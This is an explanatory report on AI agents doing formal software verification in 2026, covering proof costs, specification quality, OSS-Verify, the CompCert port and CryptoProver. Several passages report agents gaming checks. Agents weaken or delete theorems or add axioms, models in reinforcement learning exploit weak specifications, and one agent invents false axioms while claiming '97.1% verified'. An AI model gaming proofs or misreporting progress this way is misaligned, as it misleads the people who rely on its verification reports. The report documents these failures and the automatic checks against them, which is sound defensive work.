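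Splitting a development into smaller lemmas made the work easier. The Lean test covers three files with 72 lemmas, while the corresponding Rocq files cover the same material in 49. Aria proved 75.5% of the Rocq lemmas at the first attempt and took one and a half times as long per lemma as in Lean. The choice of proof assistant may account for some of the difference.

The choice of model mattered most for long proofs. On 40 lemmas with short proofs, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 proved them all, as Opus did, but took about seven times as long. On lemmas that needed more than about 50 lines, Kimi often used up all its retries, while Opus wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines.

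A proof that the checker accepts can still be awkward to maintain. Aria's first drafts tended to handle every case separately, even when one command could have handled seven identical cases. Such a proof is more likely to break if someone adds a case. Aria therefore has a second agent rewrite each accepted proof in the library's style, and the checker examines the new version. If the rewrite doesn't meet the style rules within two rounds, Aria keeps the correct proof it already has.

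### Stopping an agent from changing the theorem

An agent that can edit the source file may find it easier to change a lemma than to prove it. Suppose it has to prove that reversing any list twice gives back the original list. It could change "any list" to "any empty list", or delete the lemma, and the file would still compile.

Kan and colleagues guard against this with a set of automatic checks:

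- Before each edit, Aria rejects any change that would add an admitted proof, a new axiom or a new import.
- After each attempt, it confirms that every target lemma is still in the file and that its statement is unchanged.
- Rocq then checks the file, and Aria stops any proof step that runs for more than 300 seconds.
- The agent can't delete files or run its own builds, since a faulty build could leave behind files that disrupt later checks.

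*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports agents cheating on hard problems by adding an axiom or by weakening or rewriting the theorem. General coding agents did this most often. Unlike exploiting the soundness bugs in Lean, these tricks require no knowledge of how the checker works.

### Did the model remember the proofs?

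Iris has been public since 2015, so Claude Opus 4.7 was probably trained on many of the original proofs. Kan and colleagues cut off the agent's access to the internet and to the project's version history, which stopped it from looking up the deleted proofs. It could still have reproduced proofs memorized in training.

Aria's proofs reportedly differ from the originals except in trivial one-line cases, but a model could remember the idea behind a proof and write it differently. The retries are better evidence against simple recitation, because a model that had memorized a proof would rarely need several attempts.

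The Lean test addresses memorisation more directly, because nobody had yet proved those 72 lemmas in Lean. But proofs of the same facts existed in Rocq, so the model may have been translating them. It would still have had to make each proof work in another language with different libraries, which is useful but easier than discovering the argument.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* compared its generated proofs with the human ones. The similarity was low and fell as proofs became longer, whereas it should have stayed high if the proofs had been copied. Even among proofs of one or two lines, only 16.7% were identical to the originals.

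Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain most of these results, but it may have raised the success rates. Aria's agent also tended to look for a similar lemma nearby and adapt its proof. The agent would have less to imitate in a new project with few finished proofs.

### What it would cost to prove seL4 again

Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription, so Aria's results come without a price per lemma. Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, made a rough estimate for seL4 from another system's costs. They count about 70,000 proof goals in the verification of the kernel, and about 140,000 distinct goals over the project's whole history. They price each at $12.60, AxProverBase's average cost per problem:

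- 70,000 goals × $12.60 = $882,000
- 140,000 goals × $12.60 = $1,764,000

The seL4 team's figures imply a labour cost of $139,000 to $244,000 per person-year. At those rates, the two original refinement proofs, which took 11 person-years, cost $1.5 to $2.7 million. All the work up to the end of 2012, about 31 person-years, cost $4.3 to $7.6 million. It is unclear which body of work the 70,000 goals correspond to. If they include later proofs about security and other processors, the comparable human cost is higher than both estimates.

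AI looks cheaper on these numbers, but the estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The $12.60 is an average for mathematics problems in Lean. Many seL4 lemmas have one-line proofs and should cost less, while the hardest could cost far more.
- The average includes failed attempts, so it is the price of trying to prove a goal. If the agent succeeded on 60% of goals, each finished proof would cost $21 and 28,000 of the 70,000 goals would remain unproved.
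- The estimate includes only payments for the model. It leaves out the computers that run Isabelle and the people who supervise the work.
- Someone has already written down every goal, and all the goals are true.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed price per goal. Aleph Prover, a commercial system, solves 99.4% of the Putnam problems at an average of $68 each. At that price, 70,000 goals would cost $4.8 million, more than the human labor for the refinement proofs cost.

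### Cheaper ways to write proofs

Xu and colleagues made their estimate to argue for a cheaper design. Most agents edit a proof as a text file. When the checker reports an error on a line, the agent has to read that part of the file and ask the proof assistant which goal was open there. After an edit, the later line numbers change, so the agent has to find its place again. Each of these requests resends the whole conversation to the model, and the user pays for it.

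The AoA agent edits a proof tree that shows each step together with the goals it creates. For example, to prove that inserting x into a search tree adds x to its contents and changes nothing else, the agent starts with an induction on the search tree. This immediately produces goal 1.1, for an empty tree, and goal 1.2, for a tree with a left branch, a value and a right branch. The agent can fill in the proof of either goal by referring to its number. Once it has proved a goal, AoA hides the details to keep the conversation short. The agent writes its steps in Minilang, a proof language that leaves routine reasoning to automatic provers.

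Xu and colleagues compared AoA with Amazon's Isabelle agent on 50 proof obligations from verified programs, using GPT-5.5 for both. AoA proved 92% and Amazon's agent 38%. On the 19 goals that both proved, a small sample, AoA cost $2.20 per goal and Amazon's agent $6.60, adjusted to give both the same discount for repeated input. AoA also made about a quarter as many tool requests. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tree from that of Minilang.

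Yao and colleagues reduced costs in another way, with a system called CoCo-Prover that selects which goals get an expensive attempt. It first tries automation without a model. For the remaining goals, it can prompt a model for a proof, propose a helper lemma that several goals could share, or look for a counterexample. In a test on 30 problems, removing the helper-lemma step raised the cost by 42% and left three problems unsolved.

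The following table applies the price of each system to 70,000 goals:

| System | Kind of goal | Cost per goal | Cost of 70,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | Competition mathematics | $68 | $4.8 million |
| AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 | Mathematics | $12.60 | $880,000 |
| AoA with GPT-5.5 | Obligations from verified programs | $3.90 | $270,000 |
| CoCo-Prover with GPT-5.6-Terra | Obligations from verified programs | $0.90 | $63,000 |
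| CoCo-Prover with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Obligations from verified programs | $0.41 | $29,000 |

The last three prices cover only successful proofs, so they are too low for a project that needs every goal proved. AoA failed on about 11% of its goals, and CoCo-Prover failed on 11% with GPT-5.6-Terra and 5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Proof obligations of this kind are also more self-contained than many seL4 lemmas. Even so, paying for the model now looks like a small part of the cost of re-proving a system like seL4, if the statements already exist.

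### What people had already decided

People had done much of the hardest work before any of these experiments began. They had written the specifications, chosen definitions that made the proofs manageable and divided large theorems into lemmas. An AI system that re-proves seL4 doesn't have to find the invariants, which took most of the effort in the first refinement proof.

The AI in these experiments also doesn't have to deal with false statements. A person whose proof fails may not know whether to keep trying, change the lemma or fix the program. If the seL4 history contains 140,000 distinct goals and the current version has 70,000, about half of the goals that people once set out to prove have since changed or disappeared.

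Results are weaker when the model has to organise more of the proof itself. With GPT-5.6-Terra, CoCo-Prover solved every problem in two benchmarks that consist of single functions. On Vero, whose 43 tasks each contain many connected proof obligations from a software repository, it solved at most 26, using Gemini-3.5-Flash, and only six using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cheapest model in the table. General coding agents solved at most three.

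### Can AI write the specification?

No checker can score a specification the way it scores a proof. One alternative is to ask the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference version. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) criticises this method because a failure doesn't show whether the specification was wrong or the model couldn't find the proof of equivalence.

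Other benchmarks test a specification by running it on examples, where it must accept correct behaviour and reject incorrect behaviour. In *CodeSpecBench* (2026), the best model, GPT-5-mini, wrote specifications that did both for 47.0% of single functions. Models' specifications tended to be too loose, accepting correct behaviour more reliably than they rejected mistakes. For code from whole repositories, the pattern reversed, and specifications often rejected correct behaviour.

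Models have also done badly at specifying whole systems in TLA+, the language of Raft's formal specification. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gave models a description in English and used a program to check every state that the resulting specification could reach. The strongest model succeeded 16% of the time, or 26% if it also received the names that the test expected, so some failures probably came from mismatched names rather than misunderstandings of the system.

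*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications. With the best of four prompting methods, the models passed the check in 56 of 650 runs, or 8.6%. They never passed with the other three, but the study attributes those failures to missing modules and clashes between directories, so they are little evidence of how well the models understood the systems.

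These success rates will soon be out of date. GPT-5-mini, for example, was well behind the best models by late 2026. The models' tendency to write loose specifications is more worrying than any particular score, because a proof can succeed even when the specification is too loose, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

### DafnyCert

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a specification is weak, meaning that it allows more than one output for some permitted input. For example, a specification for sorting is weak if it requires only ascending order. A strong specification allows exactly one output for every permitted input.

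To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert alters the program and verifies it again, much as the testing kit PK did with IronFleet. It either makes small changes or replaces the whole body with something trivial. It then runs the versions that still pass verification, along with the original, on generated inputs until two outputs differ.

One program in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. DafnyCert replaced the program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny verified the replacement. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462.

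To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert uses Dafny to try to prove that two calls to the program with the same input give equal outputs, using only the specification, not the program's code. If the proof succeeds, the specification allows only one output for each input.

Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified programs from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 of the specifications were weak. That total exaggerates the problem, because the larger benchmark, VeriEquivBench, deliberately includes weak specifications. A language model was asked to write one strong and one weak specification for each task. Among files with a single program, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. The people who labelled the smaller benchmark by hand made the same mistake in 19 of 218 cases.

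A weak specification is sometimes appropriate. If a route planner may return any of several equally short routes, its specification should allow them all. A strong specification can also be wrong, for example if it requires descending order when users need ascending order. So although DafnyCert can show a reviewer exactly what a specification permits, the reviewer still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

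### Training on weak specifications

Weak specifications can also undermine AI training. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models by rewarding them for programs that Dafny verified. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some models were exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the tasks, which Tan calls specification hacking.

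Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or exploitable specifications and let the models revise their programs in response to Dafny's errors. On the remaining tasks, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method both changed, so the lower final rate doesn't measure how much of the original gain came from hacking.

An agent that writes both the specification and the proof can similarly make the proof easier by weakening the specification. A search for incorrect programs that still verify, like the one in DafnyCert, could expose many such specifications before anyone relies on them.

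## AI verification of real software: the campaigns of 2026

In 2026, several teams used AI to verify whole programs that people already depend on, including 123 open-source libraries, a C compiler and a cryptographic library that Signal uses. They mostly avoided the problem of AI-written specifications by taking specifications from existing tests, an older proof, or contracts people had written for a library's public functions.

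### From a fuzzing test to a theorem

The largest of these projects is OSS-Verify, by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification start-up. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries by reasoning about their compiled code. The work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

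The project builds on OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with one or more fuzz harnesses, which are short functions that pass the bytes the fuzzer generates to the library.

The assumption behind every harness is that no input should make the program crash. A fuzzer can test this only on a sample of inputs, while OSS-Verify tries to prove it for every input smaller than 64 MB. Lim and colleagues, who criticise the project in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

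1. The pipeline compiles the harness and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a processor architecture with a fairly simple instruction set. The compiler adds checks called sanitizers, which stop the program if it accesses memory that it shouldn't or does something that the C standard leaves undefined.
2. The pipeline combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates a theorem. The theorem is that for every input below the size limit, the program ends normally, whatever the operating system returns and wherever the program's data sits in memory.
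3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a genuine bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand, and the library's developers don't have to annotate their code.

The sanitizers make the theorem much more useful. In an ordinary C program, a read just past the end of an array often returns whatever is stored there, and the program carries on. With sanitizers, the same read causes a crash, so proving that the program never crashes also proves that this read never happens. The memory-error sanitizer marks a strip of memory around each object as forbidden. It can miss an access that jumps over the strip and lands inside another object, so the theorem may be slightly weaker than full memory safety.

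Some harnesses also check the library's results. For example, a harness may compress its input, decompress it, and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original. A proof that such a harness never crashes proves the same round-trip property as lean-zip's main theorem.

An agent that can edit the library has an obvious way to cheat, which is to make a function return immediately so that it never crashes. The project therefore penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. If a patch changes behaviour only on inputs that used to crash the program, it can't have removed a working feature. The team also logs and audits every patch.

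### 600,000 lines of proof for a small program

The team applied OSS-Verify to 239 harnesses. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to the Russian technology news site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). That is more than a hundred times the length of all seL4's proofs. A typical program has 18,000 RISC-V instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a total of a billion lines for the same project, a figure that may include abandoned attempts.

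This is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The ratio of proof to library source code can be far higher. If a harness tests a library with 400 lines of C, a proof of 600,000 lines has 1,500 lines for each line of C, compared with 23 for seL4 in 2009.

These ratios can't be compared directly because the OSS-Verify proof covers everything in the compiled program, including the C standard library and the sanitizers' checks, while the 400 lines include only the code that the library's developers wrote. A proof about machine code also has to track registers and memory addresses, which a proof about C mostly leaves to the compiler. And the seL4 team wrote and maintained its proof by hand, so it had a strong reason to keep it short, whereas nobody has to read or edit Claude's proofs.

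The seL4 ratio also reflects a stronger result. The seL4 theorem describes what every system call does, whereas most OSS-Verify theorems establish only that a program doesn't crash.

Human proof engineers' effort rose almost in proportion to proof length. At the seL4 team's rate of roughly 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken about 18,000 person-years. Nobody would have attempted that, so the figure doesn't measure what OSS-Verify saved. But it does mean that the length of an AI-written proof is no longer a useful guide to human effort. The main expense is now the text the model reads and writes. Lim and colleagues list reducing this expense as a needed improvement, along with reusing proofs about code shared by many libraries.

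### Bugs that only large inputs trigger

The proofs exposed hundreds of bugs in libraries that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. OpenNET gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. The overflow now has a public vulnerability record.

Some of the bugs appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long. Fuzzers are unlikely to find these because they normally use small inputs so they can run more of them. For example, a parser might reserve 128 bytes of memory for each comma in a file and calculate the total as a 32-bit number. With 2^25 commas (32 MB), the total is 2^32, which wraps around to zero. The parser then reserves no memory and writes out of bounds. The theorem covers all inputs up to 64 MB, so a proof has to deal with this case. The team can raise this limit, but then has to generate the theorem and prove it again.

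Claude also proved some properties beyond the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. This proof's specification came from a document that engineers had already agreed on, which is a better starting point than a harness.

### Limits of the crash theorems

The OSS-Verify model covers single-threaded programs that run on one kind of processor, with all their library code built in. Most people run these libraries on other processors, x86 or Arm, and with a different C standard library. A bug that Claude finds in the C source will usually affect them too, and the fix will usually work for them. But the proof doesn't apply to their builds, because a compiler for another processor generates different instructions.

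The theorem also applies to the patched program. Users of the library get the fixes only if the maintainers accept the patches, and each new release needs another proof. Small edits may disrupt this proof more than they would a proof about source code, since a new compiler version can change thousands of instructions even if the library's source stays the same. Machine time may be cheap enough to make repeated proofs acceptable.

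People still have to trust the harness, the theorem's wording, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and Rocq's proof checker, together with the compiler, operating system and hardware that run it. The harness is the weakest of these, because its author wrote it to find bugs quickly and didn't intend it as a specification.

### A proof that misses the second read

Lim and colleagues, fuzzing researchers at the National University of Singapore, show how software can have a serious bug even when its OSS-Verify proof is correct. Their example is a small library that reads data in pieces. One function opens a block of data, another copies the next bytes into the caller's buffer, and a third closes the block. The library tracks how far it has read.

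A read near the end of the block should return only the bytes that are left. The library gets this wrong by limiting each request to the total size of the block. Suppose a program reads a 64-byte block in pieces of 40 bytes:

| Read | Position at the start | Bytes left | Limit the library applies | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 64 | 40 |
| Second | 40 | 24 | 64 | 40, including 16 past the end |

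The harness opens the block, reads once and closes it. On the first read the position is zero, so the number of bytes left equals the total size, and the wrong limit has the correct value. The theorem is therefore true for every input, and the prover accepts it. Real programs often read files in pieces, and those that do would run past the end of the data.

Lim and colleagues built this library to illustrate the problem. It shows that such bugs can survive a proof, but not how many of the 123 libraries have them. The same limitation applies to the whole project, because each theorem covers only the calls its harness makes.

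#### Harnesses for every permitted use

They propose replacing fuzz harnesses with what they call verification harnesses, which treat their input as a list of instructions. In the example, one byte might mean "open", another "read", followed by a length, and another "close". The harness carries out these operations in the order the input gives, so proving that it never crashes on any input covers every sequence of calls that fits into the input.

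The harness has to skip any operation that breaks the library's rules, though, such as reading from a block after closing it. That read may crash the program even if the library is perfect, so allowing it would make the theorem false.

AI agents work out these rules from the code and documentation. One agent writes the harness and checks how much of the library it exercises. Another writes the ordering rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "after a close, no read happens until the next open". A final step compares the harness with the rules, so that each restriction in the harness corresponds to a stated rule. Lim and colleagues then checked the harnesses by hand and published them for 29 libraries.

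The rules that AI extracts may forbid something that real programs do. This makes the proof easier, so the mistake may go unnoticed, whereas rules that allow too much make the proof fail, and someone will probably investigate. An agent that wrongly concluded from the example library that each block permits only one read would produce a harness with the same gap as the original.

These harnesses are also much harder to prove. For a single read, the prover can follow the program from start to finish, but an arbitrary number of reads requires an invariant, such as "the position never exceeds the size of the block", and a proof that every operation preserves it. Invariants took most of the effort in seL4's first refinement proof. Lim and colleagues have released their harnesses as open challenges, so it is not yet known how much more effort they would take to prove than the originals.

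### An x86 program from start to finish

Another project has begun to address the gap between RISC-V and the processors most people use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86 that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started the project in mid-September and published the proof on 30 October, using AI models under expert guidance.

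Even a tiny program is complicated in this setting. Before the program's own code starts, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. Musl is the simpler C library that OSS-Verify used. glibc also selects fast versions of common functions to suit the processor. The string-comparison function it selected on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and four branches in musl's version. The proof had to cover glibc's version because glibc calls it during start-up.

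The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may still crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before that happens. The theorem also assumes a specific processor model and that requests to the kernel for memory never fail. OSS-Verify does not make the memory assumption. Zellic's project is therefore an early demonstration that x86 proofs are possible, on a much smaller scale than OSS-Verify.

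### Moving CompCert to Lean in six weeks

A project can reuse a good specification from an earlier verified system instead of writing its own. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) translated the verified part of CompCert from Rocq into Lean. One expert directed AI agents working in parallel, and the main work took about six weeks. The translated Rocq files contain 149,038 lines.

This is harder than translating ordinary code, because the two proof assistants differ in their logic, libraries and proof commands. For instance, CompCert uses an infinite sequence of events to describe the behaviour of a program that never stops. Rocq can define such a sequence directly as data, but the version of Lean that Wang and colleagues used can't, so the port needed another representation. The agents themselves proposed and implemented the solutions to such problems.

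Running many agents at once also creates the risk that one will mistranslate a definition and others will build hundreds of proofs on it before anyone notices. Wang and colleagues therefore had the agents translate the definitions and theorem statements first, leaving most proofs for later. They divided the work into 166 units based on CompCert's structure. Other agents then compared the translations with the Rocq originals.

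The first comparison found that 1,091 theorem statements had become simply "True", which has a trivial proof in Lean. For example, a theorem that an optimisation preserves the behaviour of every program would lose all its content. Lean had compiled all of these without reporting a problem, so they would have counted as successes if the project had measured progress only by the number of theorems Lean accepted.

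After 11 rounds of review and repair, the agents started on 4,908 proof obligations. They proved most of them automatically and the rest in further sessions guided by the expert. All the proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms.

#### What the expert did

The records show 1,071 interactions between the expert and the agents. Of these, 88.8% concerned workflow and coordination, such as deciding what to work on next. Only three gave technical direction.

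The first version of CompCert took about three person-years, roughly 26 times as long as the expert's six weeks. But Leroy had to invent the compiler's design, its invariants and the structure of its proof, and the agents started with all of these in Rocq. The port is good evidence that AI can move a large verified system to a different proof assistant with little human work, but much weaker evidence of how much work it would take to verify a new compiler.

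#### What the port leaves unproved

The new compiler leaves unverified the same parts that CompCert does. It reuses CompCert's code for reading C programs and printing the final instructions, so it inherits any bugs in that code, where people have found most of CompCert's errors. An accurate translation would also preserve any mistake in the description of the processor. The port adds some unproved code of its own to pass data between the Lean compiler and the older parts, and it supports only 64-bit x86.

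No theorem states that the Lean version matches the Rocq version, so the evidence comes from the reviews and from tests. Wang and colleagues compiled 18,807 programs with both compilers at the higher of two optimisation levels and found identical intermediate code after nine stages. They also ran 202 functions from the specification on 37.4 million inputs in both versions, again with identical results. Tests like these are much better at detecting a wrong definition than a weakened theorem. Weakening a theorem doesn't change what the compiler does, so the reviews matter more for checking the theorems.

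#### Changing the compiler afterwards

The most interesting result on the cost of maintenance came after the port, when Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the compiler's Lean version generate faster programs, and another 24 hours to do the same with the Rocq original. The main correctness theorem had to remain proved in both versions.

| | Lean version | Rocq version |
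|---|---|---|
| Reduction in running time, 29 small programs | 11.7% | 2.3% |
| Reduction in running time, ten inputs from a standard benchmark | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Variants of the compiler that passed a full build and proof check | 106 | 40 |

The reductions are relative to the original CompCert 3.17, so they include differences that existed before the agent started and don't measure how much it achieved in 24 hours. The experiment also had only one run for each version, which isn't enough to establish that Lean is easier for agents than Rocq in general.

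The agent's improvements included duplicating loop bodies and reordering instructions, the sort of changes that break proofs. In the seL4 project, verifying one optimised message-passing path took five person-months. Kernels and compilers are too different for a direct comparison, but an agent that can try 106 fully proved variants of a compiler in a day makes proof maintenance far less of an obstacle. None of these changes required a new top-level specification, because a faster compiler must still preserve the behaviour of the programs it compiles.

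### Production cryptography for $467

Cryptographic libraries offer a better comparison with human effort, since people had recently verified one of them, curve25519-dalek. Signal and other programs use this Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. Its developers report that three people spent five months verifying it.

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) produced a new proof with a system called CryptoProver, which uses Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 and checks the results with Verus. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. CryptoProver did not change the executable code.

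People supplied the contracts for the library's public functions, the mathematical vocabulary, and a collection of facts about the underlying arithmetic, some proved elsewhere and some assumed. The agent had to fill in everything between the contracts and those facts. For example, the contract for a function that encodes a curve point as bytes specifies which bytes it should return. To prove that the function meets this contract, the agent had to work out what holds after each intermediate calculation, state it as a lemma and prove it.

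Verus limits the risk of letting an agent write these internal specifications, because it checks each part of the program against the contracts of the parts it relies on. If the agent makes an internal lemma too weak, the proof of the public contract that depends on it fails. The public contracts don't have this protection, so Sun and colleagues didn't let the agent change them.

#### Comparing the two costs

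Five months of work by three people is 1.25 person-years. At the labour rates implied by the seL4 figures, that would cost about $174,000 to $305,000, several hundred times the cost of CryptoProver's run.

The real saving is smaller. The human effort presumably included writing the contracts and working out which facts the proof would need, and CryptoProver received both. The $466.99 also leaves out the researchers' time and the failed attempts they learned from while building the system. One early campaign cost $1,452. Although Sun and colleagues stopped the agent from looking up the original proof, the model may have seen parts of it in training.

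A second experiment partly answers this last objection. CryptoProver also verified the portable version of a RustCrypto library for ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, against a specification that people wrote from the published standard. Nobody had verified this code before, so there was no earlier proof to remember. The library's faster versions, which use a processor's vector instructions, remain unverified. In libcrux, some of the worst problems were in code for particular processors, so users need to know which version their machine runs.

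#### Invented axioms

In the early campaign, which seemed to succeed, Sun and colleagues removed the existing proofs from Curve25519-dalek, leaving 1,178 gaps, and told an AI agent to fill them without adding axioms or breaking other parts of the library. After running for 52 hours, the agent reported that it had verified 97.1% of the library.

A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs depended on axioms that the agent had invented. All but one of these axioms were false for some inputs. Typically, an axiom made a claim about a function's output but did not require that the output came from that function. A simple example of this flaw would be the axiom "for any numbers x and y, y is the square of x", which implies that 5 is the square of 2. Five other proofs worked in isolation but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

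In fresh sessions, the model found and proved correct versions of all 11 properties for $45. All the invented axioms that the researchers could trace came from long sessions, in which the agent had to keep rereading its own growing record.

One rule did hold throughout all 451 rounds of the campaign. A program checked after each round that the agent had not changed the specification. The agent broke the two rules that existed only as written instructions. Sun and colleagues therefore turned every rule into an automatic check:

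| What the agent might do | Check after each round |
|---|---|
| Report progress without proving anything | Count the remaining gaps |
| Add an axiom | Compare the axioms with those at the start |
| Weaken the statement it has to prove | Compare the statement with the original |
| Break a proof in another file | Verify every edited file again |
| Copy the deleted proof from the project's history | Reject any round that reads source code from the history |
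| Change the verifier's settings or the checks | Reject any edit to these files |
| Edit supplied definitions or facts | Reject any edit to frozen files |
| Use a command that skips a proof | Search for such commands |

Aria has similar protections, but the early campaign is unusual because it shows what happens without them. A company that asks an agent to verify its code and trusts the agent's report without checking it could easily end up with a "97.1% verified" library whose proofs depend on false axioms.

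The finished proof of Curve25519-dalek had no gaps, and Verus accepted all 2,031 checks in a fresh installation. The proof still relies on the supplied facts, Verus, its solver, and the compiler. Like other functional proofs, it doesn't rule out timing leaks.

### Does proving find bugs that review misses?

Many of these projects found bugs while trying to prove the software correct. Some developers now recommend attempting a proof just to find bugs, even if nobody needs the finished proof.

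The library that reads data in pieces illustrates a good reason why this might work. To prove that a read is safe, an agent has to show that the position plus the number of bytes copied never exceeds the size of the block. The code guarantees only that each number on its own doesn't exceed the size. The agent therefore can't complete the proof, and when it looks for numbers that break the condition, it quickly finds a position of 40 and a request for 40 bytes in a block of 64. A reviewer who sees that the code limits the request may assume that the limit is right.

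Category Labs develops software for the Monad blockchain. According to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), the company found that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary reviews of its C++ code but caught them when asked to construct Rocq proofs about it. This is the most direct comparison available, since the same kind of model examined the same code both ways, but it is a company's informal observation about its own work. A model also spends much longer on code when writing a proof than when reviewing it once, and the extra time could explain part of the difference.

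Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software toolkit in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of proposed fixes for bugs, including errors that depend on the timing of concurrent operations. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that these bugs are real and call the method an excellent way to find more, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the proofs are about an AI-written model of the code. This distinction is sound, although their company, Runtime Verification, has an interest in it because it sells expert verification services.

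Cherny's result also lacks a comparison with how many of the same bugs Claude would have found if he had simply asked it to look for them. OSS-Verify lacks the same comparison. Its libraries had been through years of fuzzing, but not necessarily a thorough review by a model as capable as the one that wrote the proofs.

AI review without proofs has been very productive. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Claude found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software projects in six months. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, language models' success rate rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

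OSS-Verify found hundreds of bugs in 123 libraries, a few per library. We can't tell from this whether review finds more bugs than proof, because Anthropic prioritizes severe vulnerabilities when it reports them, while a proof has to deal with every crash the harness can reach, however minor. The two efforts also covered different projects and probably had very different budgets.

The larger difference comes after the search. Anthropic's staff had examined only about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidates, because people had to check whether each one was real. A failed proof can produce a specific input that crashes the program, and anyone can confirm that by running it. Once a proof is complete, the team can also stop looking for crashes in the code that the harness covers. They can't do that after a review finds nothing more, because the next model may find something that the last one missed.

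Neither method gets the bugs fixed by itself. Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported. OSS-Verify produces a patch along with the proof, but a maintainer still has to accept the patch.

Proofs have less of an advantage for logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own implicit rules without crashing, as when an online shop lets a customer use the same voucher twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs and found that the simplest methods worked best. The study's summary doesn't name the methods, so the result is evidence against elaborate procedures in general but doesn't settle whether attempting a proof would help.

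A theorem about crashes would not expose the voucher bug. To find it by proof, someone would first have to state the rule that each voucher works only once, and a developer who thought of that rule might find the bug by checking the code directly. A proof would then help mainly when the violation is hard to see, for example when it happens only if two orders arrive at almost the same moment.

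## Which AI infrastructure can be verified, and at what price

AI infrastructure here means the conventional software around a model. It keeps customers and agent-run code apart, protects the model's weights, grants access, assigns work to machines, serves requests, and compiles the model for GPUs and other accelerators. People can specify what most of this software must do and prove that it does so, though the proofs are expensive.

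The neural network itself is harder to specify than a kernel. A kernel's specification mentions only things that the kernel defines, such as memory pages and access rights, but "behaves safely" refers to effects outside the computer. Instructions for sedating a patient are safe to give to an anaesthetist but dangerous to give to a kidnapper, and nobody has a formula that separates the two cases. A team could prove that the serving code multiplies the right matrices, but this would show only that the program computes the network's answer correctly, not that the answer is harmless. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) also note in *FM-AGENT* how hard it is to define formally what a language model's output must satisfy.

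### Six components

The table compares the main components and gives rough orders of magnitude for their size and rate of change. It includes three systems not yet described: the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers in Amazon's cloud; Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules; and Anvil, a framework for verifying programs that manage clusters of machines.

| Component | Lines of code | Rate of change | Specification | Best verified example | Likeliest remaining failure |
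|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of customers and agent-run code | Tens of thousands | Slow | Clear | Nitro Isolation Engine, seL4 | Devices, side channels |
| Encryption of weights and traffic | Tens of thousands | Slow until an algorithm is replaced | Very clear | HACL*, curve25519-dalek | Wrappers, stolen keys |
| Access control | Tens of thousands | Moderate | Clear for the engine, unclear for each customer's rules | Cedar | A wrong rule |
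| Cluster management | Thousands per controller, millions in all | Moderate to fast | Clear for some controllers | Anvil's controllers | Unproved parts of the cluster |
| Model serving | Up to a million | Often weekly | Clear for a few properties | No complete server | Mixing up customers' data, timing leaks |
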